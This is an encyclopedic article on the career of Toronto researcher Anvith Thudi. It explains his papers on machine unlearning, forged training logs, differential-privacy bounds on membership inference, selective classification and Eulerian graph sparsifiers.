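# Anvith Thudi: career and research on machine unlearning and privacy

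## Education, supervisors and collaborators

Anvith Thudi is a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in the same city. Thudi works mostly on privacy and machine unlearning, which means removing the effect of chosen training data from a trained model. Thudi's best-known result is that nobody can tell from a model's weights alone whether its owner unlearned a given piece of data, because other data could have produced the same weights.

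### Training, unlearning and privacy

Most neural networks are trained with minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the training program picks a few examples, computes the gradient (how a small change in each weight would change the model's average error on those examples), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so one example influences every later step, and that influence isn't stored in any single place in the finished model where it could be deleted.

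The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes a "right to be forgotten", which lets people require an organisation to erase their data in some circumstances. Exact unlearning meets such a request with a procedure whose result does not depend on the erased data, such as retraining the model without it. Retraining a large model is expensive, so many researchers work on approximate unlearning, which changes the trained model to resemble one retrained without the data.

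Differential privacy (DP) limits each example's influence in advance. In the standard definition, which Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023), in *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*, also use, a randomised training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

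A small ε means one record hardly changes the output, and δ allows a small violation of the bound. The usual method is DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise. DP limits attacks such as membership inference, in which an attacker guesses from a model whether a given example was in its training data.

### From undergraduate to doctoral student

Thudi began publishing as an undergraduate. An old members' page for the CleverHans Lab at Toronto, still online, lists Thudi as a "Mathematics Specialist Undergraduate student" interested in robustness, adversarial attacks, unlearning and verifiable learning. The page probably dates from about the summer of 2022, since it includes an intern who was at the lab that summer. By then Thudi had been co-authoring papers with the lab for more than a year.

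Thudi went directly into a doctorate. Papernot's homepage, *Nicolas Papernot*, in a copy from April 2026, lists Thudi as a Vanier Scholar and a current PhD student who started in Fall 2022, supervised jointly by Papernot and Chris Maddison. The Vanier is a Canadian graduate scholarship worth $150,000 over three years, awarded for both leadership skills and a strong academic record, according to a university notice about another winner, *Sujay Nagaraj awarded 2022 Vanier Canada Graduate Scholarship*. Thudi held it by February 2025, when *MixMin* (Thudi, Rovers and colleagues, 2025) acknowledged the support.

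The latest direct evidence of Thudi's position dates from April 2026. In February 2026, *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) gave Thudi's affiliations as the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. Maddison's homepage, *Chris J. Maddison*, names six former doctoral students in a copy from 10 November 2026. One of them, Haonan Duan, had the same two supervisors as Thudi and was still on Papernot's current list in April. Thudi is not among the six and so had probably not left by November, though absence from a list is weak evidence.

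Papernot, an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering, computer science and law, leads the CleverHans Lab and works on the security and privacy of machine learning. The lab's name predates the lab itself, as an XPRIZE biography from his time as a doctoral student, *Nicolas Papernot*, credits him as co-author of a blog and an open-source library called CleverHans. Maddison is an assistant professor of computer science and statistics who studies how the structure of real-world data shapes what models learn. Thudi wrote his unlearning and privacy papers with Papernot, and his papers on how to mix training data from several sources with Maddison.

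Both supervisors also belong to the Vector Institute, whose members usually hold a university post as well. The Province of Ontario, the Canadian government and corporate sponsors fund the institute. In *Vector researchers tackle real-world AI challenges at ICML 2025* (2025), the institute announced 45 papers at that one machine-learning conference.

### Publications and co-authors

The csauthors bibliography, *Anvith Thudi*, has 20 entries from 2021 to 2025. Five are preprints of papers that Thudi and co-authors later published under new titles, which leaves 15 separate works. The 2026 Gauss-Newton paper brings the total to 16.

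The first, in March 2021, was *Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice*. It proposed that developers record a model's intermediate weights and the data used in each training step, so that a verifier can recompute some steps and confirm that the developers trained the model. The same seven authors, with Congyu Fang as first author, examined the scheme's weaknesses in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023). The survey *SoK: Machine Learning Governance* dates from 2021.

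Two unlearning papers appeared at security conferences in 2022, after preprints in autumn 2021, according to dblp's *Anvith Thudi* page. *Unrolling SGD* examines what makes approximate unlearning easier or harder. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* contains the argument about weights. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (November 2026) cites *Unrolling SGD*.

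In 2024, Thudi had two papers on how much a model reveals about single training examples, *Gradients Look Alike* and *From Differential Privacy to Bounds on Membership Inference*. The busiest year was 2025, when Thudi had three papers at the machine-learning conference ICML: *MixMin*, *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* and *Fast Exact Unlearning of Fine-Tuning Data for LLMs*. Thudi also had another data-mixing paper, *MixMax*, at ICLR and a cryptography preprint on sampling from discrete distributions.

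Papernot co-authored most of these papers. Apart from the supervisors, Thudi's main collaborators have spent time in the same lab. The table combines Papernot's April 2026 list with the papers on CleverHans' page *Anvith Thudi*.

| Co-author | Time in Papernot's group | Position in the April 2026 list | Papers with Thudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hengrui (Nick) Jia | PhD student from Fall 2020 | PhD student, Toronto | both proof-of-learning papers, the governance survey, the auditable-definitions paper, *Gradients Look Alike* |
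| Ilia Shumailov | Postdoctoral fellow from Fall 2021 | Research scientist at Google DeepMind; junior research fellow at Oxford | the auditable-definitions paper, both 2024 privacy papers |
| Varun Chandrasekaran | Visiting PhD student, Fall 2019 | Assistant professor, University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | both proof-of-learning papers, the governance survey, *Unrolling SGD* |
| Stephan Rabanser | PhD student, Fall 2020 to Summer 2025 | Postdoctoral fellow, Princeton | two papers on models that abstain |
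| Andrei Muresanu | MSc student from Fall 2025 | MSc student, Toronto | *Fast Exact Unlearning* |

Papernot's list may give outdated jobs for people who have left. In April 2026 it still listed two former interns as working at Google Brain, which became part of Google DeepMind in 2023, so Shumailov's job in particular may have changed since Papernot last updated the entry.

### Thinning out directed graphs

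One of the 2024 papers is about graph algorithms rather than privacy. In *Better Sparsifiers for Directed Eulerian Graphs*, presented at the theory conference ICALP 2024, Sachdeva, Thudi and Zhao (2023) studied how many edges one can remove from a network while roughly keeping its behaviour. A sparsifier of a graph is a graph on the same vertices, ideally with far fewer edges, that approximately preserves some property. Spectral sparsifiers preserve, among other things, the total weight of the edges between any group of vertices and the rest. They speed up the linear algebra used in many random-walk computations, including PageRank, which ranks web pages by their links.

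For undirected graphs with n vertices and a permitted error of ε, on the order of n/ε² edges are enough, and in general one cannot do better. But in a directed graph where every vertex on the left has an edge to every vertex on the right, preserving the weight across every directed cut requires keeping every edge. Researchers therefore restrict the problem to Eulerian graphs, in which the weight flowing into each vertex equals the weight flowing out.

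The best earlier construction, by Chu and colleagues in 2018, needed about n log⁴ n / ε² edges. It breaks most of the graph into short cycles that share no edges and flips a coin for each cycle. On heads, it deletes the clockwise edges and doubles the weight of the others, and on tails it does the reverse. Each vertex stays balanced either way. Each round removes half of the cycle edges on average, and the algorithm repeats until the graph is sparse enough.

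Sachdeva and colleagues improved on this in two ways. They first found a tighter estimate of the random error from the coin flips, which reduces the count to about n log³ n / ε² edges with an algorithm that runs in close to linear time. They then replaced the independent coins with a technique that Bansal, Jiang and Meka had developed for choosing plus and minus signs so that a sum of matrices stays small. The resulting algorithm picks directions for many cycles jointly, so the errors cancel better than they would by chance. It runs in polynomial time and, for small ε, needs about n log² n / ε² edges, ignoring log log n factors, which is a factor of log² n above the lower bound. *Eulerian Graph Sparsification by Effective Resistance Decomposition* (2024) took up the same problem nine months later and still described optimal bounds for directed graphs as elusive.

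### Models that decline to answer

Thudi's two papers with Rabanser deal with selective classification, in which a classifier may abstain when it is likely to be wrong. They are closer to his unlearning work than this subject suggests. Selective classifiers are measured by their coverage, which is the share of inputs they answer, and their accuracy on those inputs. Raising one tends to lower the other.

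In *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022) started from the fact that SGD on different datasets can produce the same final model, which also makes unlearning hard to verify. So there is a larger set of examples, beyond the real training set, on which the model could equally have trained. They hypothesized that these are largely the examples the model classifies correctly. Testing this directly would require a slow search for batches of data that reproduce an actual training step, and failing to find such a batch would not prove that none exists.

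So they looked instead at how predictions settle during training. Developers routinely save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, as it trains. For a new input, the method compares each checkpoint's label with the final model's. If checkpoints late in training still disagree with the final model, the system abstains. Their first score used only the last disagreement, which random fluctuations in training could easily distort, so they preferred a weighted average over many checkpoints.

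On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, this method allowed the classifier to label 91.2% of test images at a 2% error rate. The figure was 90.3% for the best competing method, which changes the training procedure, and 85.8% for relying on the model's own confidence. On pictures of cats and dogs, the competing method was slightly ahead, 98.2% to 97.7%. This method is therefore almost no improvement on the best existing one, but it is convenient because it works on any existing classifier whose developer kept the checkpoints.

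A year later, Rabanser and colleagues showed that this convenience is an advantage under differential privacy (DP). A common way to measure uncertainty is to train several models and check whether they agree, but every extra training run on the same data leaks more information about it. To keep an overall privacy budget of ε, each of five models can use a budget of only about ε/√5, which makes each model worse. Checkpoints all come from one run, and the DP guarantee for that run already covers anything computed from them. In experiments on four image datasets, the checkpoint method gave the best overall balance of coverage and accuracy.

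Even so, a private model can have to abstain on many inputs to recover the accuracy lost to privacy. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the private model could answer 86% of inputs at ε = 7 and 73% at the stricter ε = 1 while matching the accuracy of a model trained without DP. On CIFAR-10, it could answer 20% at ε = 3 and 4% at ε = 1.

Some of this loss is just lower accuracy. To separate that from a loss in the ability to tell good answers from bad ones, the paper compares each classifier with an ideal one of the same overall accuracy. If a model is right on a fraction a of all inputs, the ideal classifier accepts those inputs first, so its accuracy on accepted inputs stays at 100% until coverage reaches a, and is a/c at any higher coverage c. The area between this ideal curve and the real one measures how badly the model chooses when to abstain. For the checkpoint method on CIFAR-10,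 the area grew from 0.009 without privacy to 0.152 at ε = 1.

A toy experiment suggests why. The authors generated 1,000 points of one class and a single distant point of another, then trained simple classifiers at several privacy levels. All the private models misclassified the lone point, and those with stronger privacy did so more confidently. DP had hidden the unusual record, as it is designed to, and a rule that abstains only when confidence is low would have accepted the wrong answer. The authors offer this as an intuition and say that the theory is still missing. Rabanser later based a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), on the private-model paper.

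## Why a model's weights cannot show that data were unlearned

### Measuring the distance from a retrained model

Researchers have several ways to measure how close an approximately unlearned model is to a retrained one. Some compare weights, and others check whether membership inference still identifies the deleted example as training data. *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) uses the straight-line distance between the two models' weights, which it calls the verification error. Under some assumptions, a small verification error implies small differences on many other measures. The reverse does not hold, because rearranging a network's neurons changes its weights but not its outputs. Across 27 training set-ups, the verification error also had little or no relation to a membership-inference score.

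The drawback is that computing the verification error requires the retrained model, and an owner who has that model doesn't need an approximate one. The authors therefore looked for an estimate. They wrote out, or "unrolled", the final weights as a sum over all training steps, approximating each gradient by its value at the starting weights plus a correction:

w_t ≈ w_0 − η · (sum of gradients at w_0) + corrections

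Here w_0 and w_t are the weights before training and after t steps, and η is the learning rate, which scales each step. An example's share of the first sum is easy to remove. The owner computes its gradient at the starting weights and adds it back, scaled by the learning rate, the batch size and the number of times training used the example. The corrections are harder, because each step changes the point at which later steps compute their gradients. Removing one example from them would take about as many gradient-sized computations as there were training steps. The method leaves them in, and their estimated size is the "unlearning error":

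e = η² · (‖w_t − w_0‖ / t) · σ · (t² − t)/2

‖w_t − w_0‖ is the distance the weights moved during training, and σ is the average curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly gradients change as the weights change. So this kind of unlearning gets less accurate with more training steps, larger changes in the weights and more curvature.

Across 160 training set-ups, the estimate's correlation with the true verification error was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Thudi and his co-authors also used the estimate to look for ways to make models easier to unlearn from. Training for fewer steps helped but reduced accuracy. Penalising large weights, a standard technique, had no consistent benefit, because it pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their starting values. They instead penalised the spread of the model's outputs, which keeps the weights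 near their starting values. On a classifier of film reviews, this reduced the verification error from 4.35 to 0.57 while accuracy stayed at about 92%. On one CIFAR-10 model, the strongest penalty cut the unlearning error from 132 to 11.5, but accuracy fell from 77% to 35%. These are fairly easy tests, since the retrained models used for comparison left out only one training step.

*Unrolling SGD* left open how small the verification error must be before the data count as unlearned. A month later, Thudi, Jia, Papernot and a fourth author concluded in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that no threshold would be enough. The paper rejected all definitions based on closeness of weights and cited *Unrolling SGD* among the works that compare weights in this way.

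### Training logs as evidence

Their argument builds on proof-of-learning, the logging scheme from Thudi's first paper, *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini et al., 2021). The owner's log contains the saved weights, the data used at each step, settings such as the learning rate, and a cryptographic signature of the data. The signature makes it hard to substitute other data later.

A verifier first tests whether the starting weights look random, as the owner claims. The verifier then repeats only the largest updates in each pass through the data, where shortcuts are most likely to show, and checks that each result is close to the next saved weights. The match doesn't have to be exact, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

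Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to settle who owns a model and to check the work of outside computers that do part of the training. A thief who has only the final weights would have to invent a training history. According to their analysis, working backwards from those weights takes at least as much computation as training. The group's follow-up paper, however, described weaknesses in the scheme.

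An owner could try to prove unlearning the same way, by submitting a log of a training run that never used the deleted example. But here the owner is the one who might cheat, and already has a genuine log of the original training. To fake the new log, the owner would only need to change the steps that used the example.

### How other data can produce the same weights

Each step of minibatch SGD depends on its examples only through the average of their gradients. Suppose, for simplicity, that each gradient is a single number. A minibatch with gradients 1 and 3 has the same average as one with gradients 2 and 2, so both change the weights in the same way. If someone asks the model's owner to delete the example with gradient 3, the owner can replace the first minibatch with the second in the training log. After doing this at every step that used the example, the owner has a log that passes verification,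 ends in the original weights and does not contain the example.

Training without the example could therefore have produced the same model. If unlearning requires only weights that such training could have produced, the owner has unlearned the example by doing nothing. But the owner did train on it, so the same weights count as both unlearned and not unlearned. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced the weights. They compare this to differential privacy, which is also a property of an algorithm rather than of any particular output.

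Some definitions of unlearning compare the whole distribution of models that training could produce, rather than a single set of weights. Thudi and his coauthors argue that these definitions have the same problem, because an owner who can replace minibatches in every possible training log can also adjust how often each replacement occurs, so that the distributions match too. This argument is less convincing, since the owner would need a peculiar rule for sampling data, whereas a definition can specify the retraining procedure in advance. For methods with a mathematical guarantee about the distribution, they conclude only that someone still has to check that the owner used the method.

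### Forgeability

Thudi and his coauthors say that a dataset D′ forges a dataset D with error ε if, for every log that honest training on D could produce, each minibatch can be replaced with one from D′ so that every recomputed step lands within ε of the recorded weights. They call two datasets forgeable if each forges the other. Errors do not build up over the log, because each step is recomputed from the recorded weights.

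Theorem 2 gives a lower bound on the probability of forging when both datasets are random samples from the same distribution. Let b be the batch size and σ² the variance of the update from a single example, added up over all the weights. (This σ is unrelated to the curvature above.) The average of b examples has variance σ²/b, so by Chebyshev's inequality it lands ε or further from its mean with probability at most σ²/(bε²). If a minibatch from D and one from D′ both land within ε of the mean, they are within 2ε of each other. For a single log of m steps, and a D′ containing n minibatches, the probability of matching every step within 2ε is therefore at least

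[(1 − σ²/(bε²)) · (1 − (σ²/(bε²))ⁿ)]^m.

The first factor is for the original minibatch, and the second is for at least one of the n possible replacements landing near the mean.

If σ² = 1, ε = 0.1 and the batch size b is 10,000, then σ²/(bε²) is 0.01. With only a few minibatches in D′, the second factor is very close to 1, so each step matches with a probability of at least about 0.99. For 100 steps the bound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and it rises to about 0.99 with a batch size of 1,000,000. The full theorem covers every possible log at once, which multiplies the exponent by the number of logs and makes the bound far weaker, but a dishonest owner needs to forge only one log.

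Theorem 3 applies when the owner can choose the batch size and draw unlimited new examples from a distribution where any particular example has probability zero. Then, for any error ε above zero, almost every dataset is contained in a larger finite dataset that a completely separate dataset can forge. Some finite dataset is therefore forgeable whatever tolerance the verifier picks, so neither training logs nor weights are enough to define unlearning for minibatch SGD (Corollary 2).

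One forgeable dataset is enough to break a general definition of unlearning, but the theorem doesn't imply that the owner's actual dataset is forgeable, only that some larger dataset containing it is. The proof also doesn't show what the forging data look like. The batch sizes quickly become impractical as ε shrinks. With σ² = 1, keeping the probability for each step at 0.99 takes a batch of 100/ε² examples, which is 10,000 examples when ε is 0.1 and 100 million when ε is 0.001.

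The bound also relies on steps close to the average over all data, where individual examples matter least. The authors suggest that a training run with such steps may reveal less about its particular data, so the example that is easiest to hide may also have had little effect.

In a small experiment with LeNet5, an early image-recognition network, and the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, Thudi and his co-authors forged training steps with errors near 10⁻⁶ at a batch size of 1,000.

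### How hard forging is in practice

Whether a verifier would notice an error of 10⁻⁶ depends on how much error it allows. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) considered a verifier that allows no error and asked when no other data could have produced the same step. They found conditions that guarantee this, which a verifier can check efficiently from the saved weights. The conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled. In a talk, Baluta proposed using such a test in court cases where artists accuse companies of training on their work without permission.

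But demanding an exact match is often unrealistic. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) point out that even a genuine log would fail without the original hardware and software. Computers round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order machine-learning software uses depends partly on what runs fastest on the machine.

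Suliman and colleagues measured how much honest recomputations differ, for several types of network trained on tables, images and text. The errors from existing forging attacks, including the one by Thudi and colleagues, were often several orders of magnitude larger than these differences. A verifier who allows only as much error as the hardware normally causes would catch these attacks. Thudi and colleagues had conceded that their attack might not get past every verification scheme, and expected an arms race between forgers and verifiers.

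For fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues turned the search for an exact forgery into a system of linear equations. The system may have infinitely many solutions, but few of them are usable data. In an image, for example, every pixel value must lie between 0 and 255, and the label must name a single class. They conjecture, but have not proved, that finding a valid solution may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers.

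In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) studied how much of the space of possible data consists of examples whose gradient is within ε of a given gradient. Under some regularity conditions, the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the data hardly changes the gradient. With d = 10 and r = 2, making ε ten times smaller makes the bound 10,000 times smaller. The same rate holds for minibatches.

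This is compatible with Theorem 2, which keeps the error fixed as the batch size grows, because Dixit and colleagues keep the batch size fixed as the error shrinks. They conclude that a forger would need very unusual data, which a statistical test could detect. Such a test would not catch an owner who takes replacements from the real training set. Existing attacks do this, but Suliman and colleagues found those attacks' errors too large.

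So forging a log looks much harder than the 2021 paper suggested, at least against a careful verifier. The replies are less useful to someone who sees only the finished model, because they all concern individual training steps, and a verifier needs the owner's log to know what those steps were.

### Checking the procedure instead

Thudi and colleagues recommend auditing unlearning with verifiable computation, in which whoever runs a program also produces a proof that it ran correctly on particular inputs. They note that forbidding owners to alter their logs would not be enough, because an owner could present the forged log as a new training run. Even with verifiable computation, an owner could use the old log to choose forging data and then honestly run the computation on those data. Auditors would therefore also need to check where the data came from. Thudi and colleagues left the details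 to later work.

In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues gave the first cryptographic definition of verifiable unlearning. Papernot was again a co-author, but Thudi was not. In their protocol, the model's owner first proves that the model was trained on a particular dataset. After a deletion request, the owner runs an unlearning algorithm and proves both that it ran correctly and that the new training set does not contain the deleted example. They implemented the protocol for linear regression, logistic regression and neural networks, with three kinds of unlearning.

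One of the three was retraining, and another was amnesiac unlearning, which subtracts the recorded updates that involved the deleted data. Amnesiac unlearning is approximate, so a proof that the owner carried it out correctly doesn't show that it removes the example's influence. Researchers are still working on proofs of this kind. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm a computation without revealing the private data behind it, and includes defences against forging.

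Checking such proofs may take too much computation for ordinary users, so Thudi and colleagues suggest that a regulator could do it for them. Here they draw on *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning governance by Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021). The survey separates accountability (holding someone responsible when a system fails) from assurance (giving people grounds for confidence that the system meets its requirements).

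Because of forging, a regulator who relies on a training log may accept a false one. It is also harder to blame a model's failure on particular data if other data could have produced the same weights. Thudi and colleagues give the example of unfairness. If forging is possible, an investigator cannot attribute a model's bias to its data alone and has to examine the training algorithm too. To be sure that data were unlearned, users would need a certificate that the model's owner carried out a sound unlearning procedure.

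In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) address the separate question of whether a procedure is sound, using a statistical test. They use the ε of differential privacy to measure how easily the unlearned model can be distinguished from one trained only on the remaining data. In each trial, they divide some batches of data at random into two halves. They train a model on one half and the rest of the data, without ever training it on the other half, then unlearn the half they used. An auditor examines the unlearned model and guesses which batches were in which half. If the guesses are right more often than chance allows for a given ε, the true ε must be larger.

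On CIFAR-100, when the data to forget were chosen at random, training further on the remaining data gave a lower bound on ε of 81.5. Since ε is an exponent, a guarantee with a value that large is worthless. The worst result, 142.5, came from a method based on second derivatives. Its mathematical guarantee covers only convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate local minima, and the losses of neural networks are not convex. Two methods whose guarantees do cover neural networks had much smaller bounds.

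A low bound is weaker evidence than a high one. For one of the methods with a valid guarantee, the bound stayed near zero even when the permitted ε was 100,000, so the auditor may have missed some remaining influence. The test also requires running training and unlearning many times on data the auditor chooses. It can expose a bad algorithm, but it can't show whether a company used a good one on a particular model.

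## How much privacy a single training example has

Differential privacy (DP) gives the same guarantee for every example in every possible dataset. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that the guarantee holds even if the attacker already knows every record but one. Such a strong guarantee usually makes models less accurate, and *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) lists the noise that DP-SGD adds among the main causes. In three papers, Thudi and co-authors worked out what DP, or training with noise, implies for one kind of attack or for one particular example.

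### A limit on membership inference

*Bounding Membership Inference* (Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who knows a pool of possible training examples and wants to find out whether the model's owner used one of them, x. Each example enters the training set independently of the others, and x enters with probability p. The attacker examines the finished model and answers yes or no. The paper gives an upper bound on the attack's precision, the probability that a "yes" is correct. Precision matters because an attacker who rarely says yes, but is always right when they do, could have poor overall accuracy and still expose people.

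Suppose the attacker says yes whenever the model falls in some set S. Pair each training set D that contains x with D′, the same set without x. Because x enters independently, D′ is (1 − p)/p times as likely as D. If training satisfies DP with δ = 0, then training on D′ produces a model in S with at least e^−ε times the probability that training on D does. Adding up all the pairs gives

P(S and x not used) ≥ e^−ε · ((1 − p)/p) · P(S and x used).

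By Bayes' rule, the probability that a "yes" is correct is then

P(x used | S) ≤ 1 / (1 + e^−ε · (1 − p)/p),

which is the paper's Theorem 1. Put in terms of odds, seeing the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. With ε = 1 and p = 0.5, the odds rise from 1 to at most 2.72, which is a probability of about 0.73. With p = 0.1, they rise from 1/9 to at most 0.30, or a probability of about 0.23. The paper's own example, with ε = 2 and p = 0.01, gives 6.9%.

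The proof's only inequality is the DP guarantee, so improving the bound requires knowing more about the training algorithm or the data. At p = 0.5, the bound equals the best earlier bound on accuracy, by Humphries and colleagues. For other values of p, Sablayrolles and colleagues had an earlier bound of p + ε/4. When ε = 1 and p = 0.1, their bound is 0.35 and the new one is 0.23.

DP-SGD only gives the weaker guarantee with δ above zero, for which Theorem 1 fails. The paper's counterexample is a model with a single weight, trained for one step with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The final weight follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 4, and using x shifts the curve down by 1. An attacker who says x was used only when the weight is extremely low will hardly ever say yes, but will nearly always be right when it does, because such low weights are many times more likely if x was used. Theorem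 2 therefore adds a correction that depends on how often the attacker says yes. The correction is negligible at δ = 10⁻⁵ if the attacker says yes at least a tenth of the time when the owner did use x.

### Training on a random part of the data

Adding noise reduces ε, but it can't bring the limit below p, the probability the attacker assigned before seeing the model. Training on a random part of a larger pool reduces p. An owner who uses a random tenth of the pool instead of a random half can raise ε from 1 to about 3.2 and keep the limit at 0.73. Training then needs less noise, which may make up for the smaller dataset.

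Thudi and colleagues tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They fixed the limit at the values that p = 0.5 gives with ε = 1, 2 and 3, then varied p and adjusted ε to keep the limit the same. On MNIST, accuracy was often best at p = 0.5, so using less data often did not help. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy during training tended to come at p = 0.3, and final accuracy was often highest at p = 0.1. They also ran LiRA, then the strongest membership-inference attack, on the first 1,000 training examples of each dataset. It always beat guessing that every example had been used in training. Its margin depended mainly on p and less on ε, and was smallest when p was low or high.

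This protection depends on nobody finding out which examples the owner picked. At p = 0.1 and ε = 3.2, the model can move an attacker from 10% to 73% confidence, which takes much more evidence than moving from 50% to 73%. Someone who already has other reasons to suspect that the owner used x could combine them with that evidence and become more than 73% confident. The journal version, *From Differential Privacy to Bounds on Membership Inference* (Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), describes the bounds as a complement to DP, not a replacement. It also adds a third dataset, SVHN-extended, of house-number photographs.

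Training on less data is also bad advice for a model trained without DP. In *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned networks became less vulnerable as the number of examples per class increased. The two results are compatible because each example has more influence in a small training set, and Thudi's scheme relies on DP to limit that influence.

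Other researchers have derived limits on membership inference without using ε. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022), by Mahloujifar and colleagues, analyses the noisy steps of DP-SGD directly. Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues do the same in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, and argue that limits based only on ε and δ are meaningful only when there is enough noise to badly reduce accuracy. An owner who knows the training algorithm is DP-SGD can therefore probably get a tighter limit than the one in Theorem 1. However, Thudi and colleagues point out that the analysis by Mahloujifar and colleagues treats all the other training data as fixed, whereas their own allows the whole training set to be random.

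The 2022 version also proposes using the bound for unlearning. If the probability that the owner never used an example is high enough, the owner could claim that there is nothing to delete. Suppose the owner draws about 100 examples from a pool of 10,000 and trains with ε = 1. Given the model, the probability that any particular example was not used is then at least 97.3%. If the owner wants to be at least 80% confident that none of the deleted examples were used, this covers eight requests. (The paper's formula would allow 60, but it has e^−ε where the paper's own bound requires e^ε.) This provides only what the authors call plausible deniability, because the model stays the same even if the owner did train on the data.

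### Why some examples leak less

In *Gradients Look Alike*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) asked why, for many examples in ordinary datasets such as CIFAR-10, even strong attacks on DP-SGD succeed much less often than its privacy guarantee allows. The general analysis behind the guarantee cannot be improved, because attacks on some specially chosen datasets do succeed as often as it allows. Either the attacks on ordinary datasets are still too weak, or many of the examples have more privacy than the guarantee implies. The paper supports the second explanation.

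At each step, DP-SGD clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C, adds up the clipped gradients in the minibatch, adds noise in proportion to C, and divides by the expected minibatch size. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) traces this procedure to Google's original version of the algorithm. One example can change the sum by at most C, which is called the sensitivity. The standard analysis assumes that every example changes the sum by that much at every step.

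In fact, adding an example changes the sum by exactly the length of its own clipped gradient, whatever else is in the minibatch. This is often much less than C, especially once the model fits the example well. Thudi and colleagues put this actual length into the standard formula (Theorem 3.2). They measure leakage by the Rényi divergence, which describes how far apart two probability distributions are, here the possible results with and without the example. It has an order α, and higher orders give more weight to rare but revealing results. In the simplest case, α = 2, the leakage in one step is at most

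ln(1 + q² · (e^(g²/σ²) − 1)),

where q is the probability that the example is in the minibatch, g is the length of its clipped gradient and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. When g is small compared with σ, this is roughly q²g²/σ², so an example with a gradient a tenth as long leaks about a hundredth as much.

The paper's title refers to a different effect, which doesn't occur in standard DP-SGD. Ordinary SGD divides by the actual minibatch size, so it uses the average gradient. Adding an example to a minibatch of n others moves the average by (its gradient − the old average)/(n + 1). If the gradient resembles the others, the average hardly moves, and an observer can't tell whether the example was there. Theorem 3.6 covers this case by comparing all the minibatches that training could draw with and without the example. Larger minibatches then give more privacy because their averages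 are more alike, whereas a higher sampling rate reduces privacy with the usual sum. But the average is impractical for private training because a single example can move it by about C in a minibatch of only one or two, so the general guarantee requires far more noise.

### Adding up the leakage over training

How much each training step leaks about an example depends on the current weights, which are random. The standard method assumes the worst possible weights at every step and adds up the leakage. Theorem 3.3 instead averages over the weights that training actually reaches, with the leakiest weights counting for more.

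The proof works backwards from the last step and separates one step at a time. Each separation raises the order α for the steps before it, which increases the measured leakage. A parameter controls how fast α grows. If it is 2, α roughly doubles with every step, which makes the bound useless after a few dozen steps. If it is very large, α hardly grows, but the average turns back into the worst case. The authors set it to three times the number of steps, so α at most doubles over the whole run. The bound can still be worse than the standard one for the first few steps, when gradients are large.

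These theorems are proved, but the figures for real examples are estimates, because nobody can calculate the average exactly for a neural network. The authors trained ten models on MNIST and measured gradients during training. For most of the examples they checked, the estimates varied little between runs.

In these experiments, the average leakage of 100 random MNIST examples fell further below the standard bound as training went on. For some of the 500 CIFAR-10 examples, the guarantee for a single step was more than ten times better than the standard one, mostly in the second half of training. Examples the model classified correctly leaked less on average than those it got wrong. So the improvement is smallest for unusual or difficult examples, which attackers can already identify most easily.

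More noise did not always reduce leakage as much as expected. For the 10% of MNIST examples with the lowest leakage, training with the lower noise level for ε = 10 gave disproportionately low leakage compared with the level for ε = 1, probably because a model trained with less noise fits these examples better, which makes their gradients smaller.

### Whether an owner can publish the figures

Telling people how much privacy their own data have would be useful, but publishing these figures could reveal information about other people in the private dataset, because the figures are computed from gradients of models trained on it. Each example's guarantee also holds only for a particular set of other examples, so an attacker who can influence the rest of the training data may be able to get around it.

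Thudi and colleagues note that if an owner calculates the figures for an internal audit and releases only the model, the original DP guarantee still holds, because nothing released depends on the audit. If the owner instead uses the figures to remove the least private examples and then retrains, private information affects the released model. To keep a DP guarantee in that case, the owner would need to limit how much each example can change the figures and how much the figures can change the training, which the paper leaves to future work.

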